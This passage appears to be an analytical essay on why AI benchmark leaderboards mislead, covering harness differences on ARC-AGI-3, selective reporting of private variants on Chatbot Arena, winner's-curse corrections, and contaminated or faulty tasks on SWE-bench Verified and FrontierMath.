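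A difference of more than 5% does not mean that anyone was dishonest. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance. On an exam with 30 questions, two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points. Some of the disagreements may be between two outside organisations, with no developer involved. The two testers may also have used different settings, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. A model that reaches this limit before it finishes reasoning will usually get the question wrong, and 95.6% of the 50,461 combinations have no record of the limit.

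The missing settings are a bigger problem for someone compiling a leaderboard than the disagreements. If two scores differ by eight points and both testers published their settings, an outsider can re-run the test each way and find out why. Without the settings, an outsider can't tell an honest difference in method from inflation. For agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, Reuel and colleagues also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and found neither for any agentic result.

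This audit and Epoch AI's comparison could both be right. A careful tester running a simple test on well-known models gets scores close to the developers' numbers, while various testers running everything else, mostly without recorded settings, often get scores that are not close to each other.

### The price of two exclusion rules

Excluding every result that only the model's developer has reported would remove 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones, by Reuel and colleagues' count. The safety figure covers only published results. The 15.1% figure understates the damage to a leaderboard of current models, because the count includes thousands of models that nobody would now consider using. Outsiders' results usually come later, so the rule removes the most from the newest models, which are the ones readers want to compare. Agentic tests are also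 among the closest to how people now use AI at work, and they are expensive to repeat.

A stricter compiler might require two independent parties to have reported each result. That rule would remove at least 98.2% of the pairings and leave about 900, fewer than one for every six models, which is too few for a general leaderboard. In 180 of the remaining pairings, one of the parties was the developer.

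Requiring the basic settings for a rerun would remove almost as many results if a compiler applied the rule to existing ones, including every agentic result. But meeting the requirement for new entries would take very little effort, because a developer knows what temperature and answer limit it used and only has to write them down. Of these three rules, this one is most likely to improve the evidence rather than just reduce the amount of it.

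### One benchmark, several harnesses

Even when a test can be repeated under published settings, someone has to choose which settings to use, and scores can depend heavily on that choice. ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's reasoning tests, is an example. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number typical human players needed.

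In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games. OpenAI thought this was oddly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and blamed the harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with "compaction", which summarises older material. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

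According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests soon showed that the harness mattered as much as OpenAI had said. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the next model's results on the hidden games under two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations.

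| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less.

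The harness can also change which model wins. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which are 100% on a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard harness as 79%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter of its own. Astra therefore leads by about two points when each model uses its developer's features, and Fable leads by about nine when both use the standard harness.

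Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that passage. The technology site TNW later complained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that people were comparing this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and admitted that its own coverage had done the same. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement, but about 37 points of the 99.9% came from the change of harness.

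### Whether the harness is part of the achievement

A developer builds its own tools for managing a model's memory, and customers benefit from them, so the case for leaving them out is weaker than the case for removing fielders' contribution from the rating of a pitcher, who doesn't choose his fielders. OpenAI argues that people comparing models should rely on tests that use the settings in its products, ChatGPT and Codex. This is right for a buyer who plans to use those products, for whom the standard score would be misleadingly low.

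ARC Prize argues that a standard harness isolates what the model itself can do, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. But a shared interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it handicaps them in a way that might not affect a differently trained model. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had just been thinking. However, ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves, so an outsider can confirm the score but cannot see how the model achieved it.

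A score is harder to credit to the model when someone builds a harness around one benchmark. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, reached 95.35% with Schema. The researchers label this score as self-reported and unverified. Some of the gain came from second attempts, because they re-ran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Even so, most people would credit much of the rise from 38% to 95% to Schema's developers, since OpenAI's model was the same throughout.

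A reasonable rule is to count a harness as part of a developer's entry if ordinary customers get it with the model and nobody wrote it for the test. This rule includes OpenAI's adapter and excludes Schema. ARC Prize applies similar reasoning to PRO-LONG, a harness that let Astra write and run its own code. ARC Prize credits the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, partly because the human players had no such tools.

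ARC Prize independently tested both setups, so Astra's 100% need not be excluded as unverifiable. The dispute is over whether to credit the model or the harness for the score. ARC Prize now publishes the two results separately and labels the harness, much as FanGraphs put its disputed pitching components in their own columns. A compiler who needs a single ranking should use one type of harness for every model and say which, because taking each model's best available score would compare some models with an adapter to others without one.

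### Who gets onto a leaderboard

Independent testing avoids most of these problems with self-reported scores, but the funding available for it limits which models a leaderboard can cover.

ARC Prize's Verified leaderboard has some of the strictest entry rules. ARC Prize chooses which models to test, and commercial ones must come from a service with more than $10 million in monthly revenue. The theory is that a company with so many paying customers has to build a model that works generally, rather than tune it to one benchmark. But the rule also excludes new companies below the threshold, even if their models are excellent. Everyone else has to use the Community leaderboard, where submissions get only a light review.

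Entries can move from one board to the other. ARC Prize may select an exceptional community entry if the whole system is open source, runs in under 12 hours and costs no more than $10,000. It then runs the entry on the hidden tasks and compares the result with the score on the public ones. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, the two scores must be within three percentage points. ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 of the entrant's costs for a verified high score. This process is similar to the random check suggested in the previous section, except that ARC Prize checks only the most impressive claims. That is a sensible use of a small budget, since those claims affect the top of the table, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how reliable the ordinary entries are.

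ARC Prize is funded by donations, including some from AI companies whose models it ranks, so the arrangement deserves some suspicion. ARC Prize discloses its donors, gives them no say over testing or publication, and requires staff and board members with a stake in a company to stay out of decisions about it. A panel of outside academics reviews the methods, but not each result.

Cost also affects the quality of the verified scores. ARC Prize runs each test once, whereas Epoch AI usually runs GPQA Diamond 16 times. Sixteen runs of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness would have cost more than $400,000. The policy caps any single run on the hidden tasks at $10,000, and according to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems below that amount. All of Astra's published runs cost more than $17,000, so a strict cap on the listed price would have excluded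 the leading model. Either the cap refers to something other than the listed price, or ARC Prize made an exception for Astra.

Verification also causes delays. ARC Prize promises to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, a long time when new models appear every few weeks. Testing a model before its release can avoid the delay, but the developer may change the model after the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported 75.7% for an early version of OpenAI's o3, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI later confirmed that the version it released to the public was different from the one whose scores ARC Prize had verified.

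ARC Prize's results page has 38 entries dated between June 9 and November 20, 2026. All 38 have a score on ARC-AGI-2, but only 19 have one on ARC-AGI-3, the newer and more demanding test. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 are among the 19 without an ARC-AGI-3 score.

Epoch AI's benchmarking hub is less strict about where a result comes from. It accepts outside results, including some from tests that would be too expensive for it to run, so readers have to rely on other people's checking for some of the most demanding tests. For the tests it runs itself, it leaves out models it can't access, including those a company uses only internally. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, outsiders can see a model's work in the published logs for only ten public questions, because publishing the rest would give the questions away.

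Artificial Analysis runs all the evaluations in its index itself, so it never has to decide how far to trust developers' self-reported scores. But its choice of harness affects the whole ranking.

Many people see a score in an advertisement or a news story and never look at the leaderboard it came from. ARC Prize tries to reach them with a badge, which developers may display only beside verified scores. The badge would not have prevented the confusion over Astra's 99.9%, because that score was verified. Readers needed to see the name of the harness next to the number.

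## Unreported attempts and selection of the best result

A score can mislead readers even if an independent tester has confirmed it and named the harness beside it. This happens when the developer tests many versions of the model and publishes only the best result. Every result depends partly on luck, and the highest of many tends to be a lucky one.

### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants of a model. Each measured score is the same true score μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard error σ. The chance that one score is less than x standard errors above μ is Φ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The best score is below that level only if all N scores are, which has probability Φ(x)^N.

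For 27 variants, this chance reaches one half at x = 1.95, so the best score is as likely as not to be at least 1.95 standard errors too high. The average is slightly larger:

expected best score = μ + c·σ, where c = ∫ x·N·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The multiplier c is 0.56 for two variants, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The first few extra attempts therefore inflate the best score the most.

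Correlated errors reduce the inflation. When variants take the same test, questions that happen to suit them all raise all their scores, and this shared luck doesn't affect which variant scores highest. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation falls to c·σ·√(1−ρ). A model that solves 79% of 500 coding tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. Picking the best of 27 equally capable variants would add 3.6 points on average if their errors were independent, but 1.8 points if the correlation were 0.75.

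Real differences between variants make the published score higher, but also more accurate as a description of the chosen variant. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of d and the errors are independent, the best measured score is on average c·√(d² + σ²) above the typical variant. A fraction d²/(d² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. (This is the same fraction as the best weight for an inflated score, S/(S + B), derived earlier.) With 27 variants, a σ of 6.3 points and a d of 20, the lead is 42 points, of which 38 are real and 4 are luck. With no real differences, the lead is 12.7 points, all luck.

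### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The main dispute over hidden attempts concerns Chatbot Arena, which was renamed LMArena and is now Arena. According to LMSYS (2024), which developed the site with researchers at UC Berkeley, it launched in May 2023. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, called its leaderboard one of the most referenced in the field.

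A simple win rate would favour models that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength β and assumes that

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

Arena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts each strength β to a score of 1,000 + 400β/ln 10. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points wins about 51%.

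In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the standard error of a score is about 347/√n after n votes between evenly matched models. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Each variant has its own votes, so the errors should be nearly independent. A developer that tested 27 equal variants with 3,000 votes each would therefore gain about 12.7 points by publishing the highest score.

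### Meta's private variants

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest. Arena had removed private tests from the data it released, so they looked for them on the live site. From January to March 2025 they sampled 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. (Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity.)

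"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed to Meta 27 private variants tested before it released Llama 4, and attributed ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Another 14 anonymous models never identified their maker.

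Developers could see the private results and leave the disappointing ones unpublished. In April 2025, a Llama 4 model reached second place. Arena's organisers soon said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version that ranked second was therefore not the one Meta had released for general use. Nobody outside Arena and Meta knows how the 27 variants scored, so the 12.7 points above are an illustration, not an estimate of Meta's gain.

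Singh and colleagues estimated the possible gain with a simulation and a live test. The simulation assumed variants with differing true scores around 1,200. Its results are unclear because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In the live test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

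Chance could easily explain the difference between the identical copies. If the published margins of about 21 points are the usual 95% intervals, the scores of two identical models will differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is a little over two standard errors, which is modest evidence of a real difference.

Private tests also give developers data. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt users send to it, while one whose model runs on someone else's service could request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) combined. Some models also appeared in battles far more often than others. The highest daily share for a Google or OpenAI model was 34% of battles, compared with 3.3%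 for the start-up Reka. These peaks are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of several daily figures from samples of 100 to 200 battles.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, the version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. This suggests the extra training taught the model to answer Arena-style prompts rather than making it more capable overall.

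### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed most of the main claims. It said the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation confused random error with real differences between models, and that helping a developer find its best model "is part of a benchmark's job".

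Singh and colleagues nearly agree with LMArena about identical variants. For 50 of them, Singh and colleagues used an upper-limit formula and got a gain of 17.7 points, while the exact multiplier gives 14.3. They disagree more about variants that differ. Singh and colleagues count the best variant's whole lead as bias, whereas LMArena counts only the part due to luck. LMArena is right that a developer doesn't overstate a model's quality by choosing one that is truly better. But the developer still has an advantage over a rival that entered only one variant, and Singh and colleagues are right to object if the rival didn't know it could enter more.

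LMArena also answered that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not rebut the complaint, because a developer exploits that noise by publishing the higher score.

Its claim that fresh votes quickly reduce the bias to zero is too strong if the private votes stay in the calculation. After 3,000 private votes and 3,000 fresh ones, half the original bias remains. Reducing the bias from 12.7 points to one would take about 35,000 fresh votes.

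LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere's total includes variants it entered for this study, so it is weak evidence of how widely other small developers knew of the option.

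LMArena denied having an unstated policy, noting that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. The passage Willison (2024) quoted from those rules allows anonymous testing. But LMArena also promised in its reply to "explicitly state" in future that providers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

LMArena corrected the share of open models from 8.8% to 40.9%. Most of the difference depends on whether open-weight models count as open, because Singh and colleagues' published figures of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones add up to 38.6%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve users' experience. It also pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the ArenaHard experiment. That experiment is good evidence that Arena data help with Arena-like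 prompts, but it can't show how many points a developer would gain on the real leaderboard.

### What Arena has changed

LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it adopted covers more models but is vaguer about the number of votes required. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since 18 September 2025 a "preliminary" tag has applied to any model that was tested anonymously and then released, until it has "enough" fresh votes.

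Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena's policy dated 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addresses the problem with Llama 4 by requiring a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

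Arena still allows hidden attempts. Its October 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require anyone to publish that number. But if a model is already public, nobody can stop its test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

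The preliminary tag warns readers about a score but does not correct it. Arena can also recalculate a score from later votes alone. In July 2026 it did this for Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards, counting only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason.

### Luck at the top of an honest leaderboard

Even if every developer entered once and published every private result, the ranking would still involve selection, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate its size by repeatedly drawing a smaller benchmark from the original and re-ranking the models.

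For a benchmark with T tasks, the method draws m of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates every model's score on that sample. It finds the model in first place and subtracts the model's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. This difference shows how much luck helped the model win that draw. The method averages the difference over thousands of draws and rescales it:

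correction for rank k = √(m/T) × average of (sample score − full score) for the model ranked k in each draw

The corrected score is the published score minus this amount. Xu and colleagues set the sample size m at T^0.9, or 268 tasks out of 500. Samples of all 500 would handle near-ties badly, because chance differences between equal models in the original table would look real. In smaller samples, new noise mostly hides those differences. The square root then reduces the correction because the full benchmark is less noisy than the samples.

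They applied the correction to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, each usually a model together with its scaffold. Two entries shared first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The third-place entry fell from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the leaders' advantage over it shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1. The leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry in 26.4%.

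The same draws give each entry a range of plausible ranks. For the leaders, the range that covers 80% of the draws is first to sixth. Xu and colleagues group neighbouring entries into a tier if all their ranges share at least one rank, which puts 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier. If the ranges cover 95% of the draws instead, the top tier has 24 entries.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Developers announced many of these records as progress, but a gain that small may be luck. It may also be real, because selection inflated the previous record too, and some of the inflation cancels out when the two scores are compared.

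Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for inflation in the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. Halving the inflation requires roughly four times as many tasks.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked the scores on the other half. The correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The correction therefore removes most of the bias without making any single score very precise. It can also overcorrect when one model is clearly ahead. In an example with two models ten points apart, the winner's true inflation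 was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18.

The method assumes that the set of models is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from one larger population. It allows models to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The proof that it works also assumes that models fall into groups, with exactly equal ability within each group and clear gaps between groups, which Xu and colleagues describe as an idealisation. Real coding tasks often come from the same software project and so aren't fully independent, but allowing for this hardly changed the result for SWE-bench Verified.

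The method uses only the entries in the table, so if a developer tested 27 variants and submitted one, the other 26 do not affect the correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting can add its own bias.

### Comparing the remedies

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, with no option to withdraw any. If all 27 scores were public, anyone could compare their spread with the expected noise, estimate how much of the spread came from real differences between the variants, and correct the best score for luck. The number of attempts alone is less useful because the effect of luck also depends on how much the variants differ. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, luck could add 12.7 points to the best score if the variants were equal, or 4 points if their true scores typically differed by 20.

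Publishing a list of failed variants could reveal what a developer is working on, and a poor result could embarrass the developer even if it never meant to release that model. Some developers might stop testing. Arena could reduce these risks by publishing the other variants' scores under code names after the chosen model is released.

Singh and colleagues also want a strict limit on how many variants a developer can test, such as three at a time. If the variants were equally good, testing three instead of 27 would cut the inflation from 12.7 points to 5.4. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three, so the limit would have to apply to the whole launch. It would also prevent useful testing. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest scorer of 27 is really 38 points better than the typical variant, while the highest scorer of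 three is only 16 points better. The limit would therefore lose 22 points of real improvement to remove about two points of inflation from luck.

That improvement matters to users, who would prefer the better model in about 55% of comparisons with the typical one. LMArena likewise defends private testing as a way to help developers suit their models to what people want. The benefit is smaller if voters reward a pleasant style that doesn't help with real work. A limit on private testing makes more sense as a way to share votes and data fairly, since volunteers provide both and a company with 27 variants uses far more of them.

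Under advance registration, a developer could still test any number of variants in private, but it would have to name the one it intended to enter before the votes that count toward the ranking were cast. Arena would publish that variant's result whatever it was. The developer would risk an unlucky result, as its rivals do, and collecting a second set of votes would delay the ranking.

Statistical correction requires nothing from developers and is worth applying to any leaderboard with close scores, but it can't replace disclosure. Excluding every entry with undisclosed attempts is the harshest option. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models, so the rule could remove many of the models that readers most want to compare. Removing a model is a drastic way to avoid perhaps a dozen points of inflation, especially when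 the leaderboard could show closely matched models as tied.

Arena would do better to exclude the votes that the developer saw before choosing which model to release. Ranking the released model only on later votes would remove the effect of lucky selection from its score and keep the real improvement. This would require a few thousand extra votes and leave the model unranked at its launch, when interest is greatest. Developers would probably dislike the delay, but they could still use private tests to choose what to release.

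This works because Arena runs the tests and knows how many there were. On a benchmark with public questions, a developer can test as many variants as it likes on its own computers, so a rule against undisclosed attempts would depend on the developer's honesty. The compiler of such a leaderboard would need to run one final test on questions the developer hasn't seen.

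## Leaked and faulty test questions

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train their models on text from the internet, so a compiler can rarely be sure that a model hasn't seen the test. Contamination, the exposure of a model to questions or answers before or during a test, can inflate a score even when an independent tester has measured it correctly. Some questions also have wrong answer keys or unfair marking. A compiler can drop the affected questions, but someone has to identify them first, and the remaining questions may be too few or may no longer allow a fair comparison between models.

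### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for a test question to leak is for a word-for-word copy to end up in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks come from open-source projects that many AI developers use for training. The original programmers' fixes are also public.

Filtering exact copies of test questions out of training data leaves other versions in place. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If that model had seen the test, leaked material can enter a developer's training data even if the developer never handled the questions.

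A model that can search the web may also find answers during the test. Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath permits searching because its problems are unpublished and looking up papers is allowed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. But searching can change what a problem tests. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

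Few people would call it cheating for a model to search the literature, since mathematicians do so too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom draw on the mathematician Terence Tao's description of contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other it recombines known results, which can be legitimate research. Anyone compiling a leaderboard has to decide where in this range to draw the line before calling a question contaminated.

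### Checks for leaked questions

The most direct check for leaked questions is to search the training data. The checker cuts each question into runs of consecutive words, such as 13 at a time, and flags the question if any run also appears in the data. Developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't run this search. The method misses paraphrases and translations. It also raises false alarms, for example when a reading test quotes a well-known article that appears in the training data without the test's questions.

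Likelihood tests look for leaked questions using the model's probabilities. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and text it has trained on repeatedly tends to get higher probabilities. The checker compares the original question with several rewordings. If the original is much more probable, the model may have memorised it, or the original may be written in more ordinary language.

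A neater version uses the order of the questions. If a benchmark's file lists them in an arbitrary order, a model that never saw the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. The checker calculates the model's probability for the published order and for 99 random shuffles. For a model that never saw the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of beating all 99, which is the test's false-alarm rate. But this catches only models that trained on the file in its published order. Both versions also require the model's probabilities for text that the checker supplies, which many commercial services don't reveal.

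Another approach is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 questions modelled on GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some families of models scored up to eight points lower on the new questions, while the leading models of the time scored almost the same. This check needs no access to the training data or the model's probabilities, but it needs many new questions, and they must be exactly as hard as the old ones, or the fall will reflect difficulty instead of leaks. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between its scores on 500 old questions and 200 new ones has a standard error of 3.3 points, so a true drop of three or four points could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

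If a benchmark gains questions over time, the checker can compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training data ends. This requires an accurate cutoff date, but developers often keep training a model on newer data after the main run. The questions can also become easier or harder from year to year. Comparing models with different cutoffs helps distinguish this from a leak, because a leak should make each model's accuracy fall at its own cutoff, while a change in difficulty should affect all the models at the same date. However, the answer to a question published after the cutoff may have been available before it, as the 2011 preprint shows.

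### What outsiders can detect

OpenAI tried a more aggressive method on its own GPT-5.2 and two competitors' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each SWE-bench Verified task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original fix, and allowed it 15 turns to elicit details of the task from the tested model. A judge model graded how much task-specific information each answer contained, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed the answer.

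All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In the most convincing example, Gemini was given little more than a task's identification number and supplied the old and new versions of a rule for valid usernames. The Claude example is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. Claude quoted a programmer's comment and the code below it word for word, but those lines were in the project until the fix deleted them, so a model taking the test would see them anyway. Claude had clearly memorised the project's code, but not necessarily the solution.

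This sort of probing can prove some leaks without access to the training data, but it can't show that a model's training data was free of them, because a model trained not to recite text may still use what it memorized. OpenAI also published only examples, not the share of tasks that each model could recite, so nobody can use its results to correct the scores.

Song and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on recitation. The same model acts as both "router" and "worker". In the clean condition, a router passes a question on as fully as it can, and a worker answers from that message alone. In the noisy condition, several routers each delete part of the question, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant material, and the worker answers from their combined messages. If the model has never seen the question, the worker should do no better in the noisy condition. But the scattered clues may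 help it recall a question it has seen.

Song and colleagues ran this on 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark and found that several models did better in the noisy condition, some much more than others. They interpret the gains as a sign of contamination, which may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Several rewrites give the worker several views of the question, while the single clean router may drop something important. Some gains could also be due to chance. If the two conditions give different results on 10 of the 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about three points, and trying several numbers of routers gives each model several chances at a lucky gain. A stronger test of the method would compare a model deliberately trained on the questions with an otherwise identical one that was not.

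For now, outsiders can sometimes show that a model has seen a particular question, but they can't reliably produce the list a compiler would need to remove every leaked question and no others.

### Which SWE-bench tasks were faulty

A faulty question distorts scores even if no model has seen it, and outsiders can often find the fault by reading the question. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it had audited were faulty. OpenAI chose those tasks from the benchmark's 500 because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each audited task.

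| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description doesn't require | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Another task came from a change that fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

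The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. Nobody audited the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Because o3 solved them, few can have tests that are impossible to pass, but some may have tests that accept a wrong answer.

Leaks and faults make each other worse. If the description omits something the tests require, a model that has memorized the original fix can supply it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly require, and the model's reasoning mentioned that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over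 the previous six months.

Removing the faulty tasks could change the ranking. Suppose model P solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 faulty ones, and model Q solves 395, including 5 faulty ones. P leads 80% to 79% on the full set, but Q leads 93.3% to 88.3% on the 418 tasks without known faults.

OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting the benchmark, arguing that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work. The evidence justifies distrusting small gains near the top, but not ignoring a difference of 40 points. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although the same probing found rarer and less severe leaks there too. No model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

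A compiler who wants to keep the benchmark shouldn't just delete the 82 tasks, because the way OpenAI found them can skew the ranking. Suppose a test has 100 faulty tasks on which passing is a coin toss, and two equally good models each pass 50 of them. If an auditor examines only the first model's failures and removes the 50 faulty tasks among them, the first model will have passed all 50 that remain, and the second about 25. The first model then leads by about 25 tasks, even though the two are equally good. OpenAI's 64 attempts reduce the role of luck, but a model's habits, such as how it names functions, would have the same effect. An audit meant to correct a ranking should cover every task or a random sample.

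### Repairing questions instead of removing them

Epoch AI audited all of FrontierMath. On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all before Epoch AI changed any scores. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

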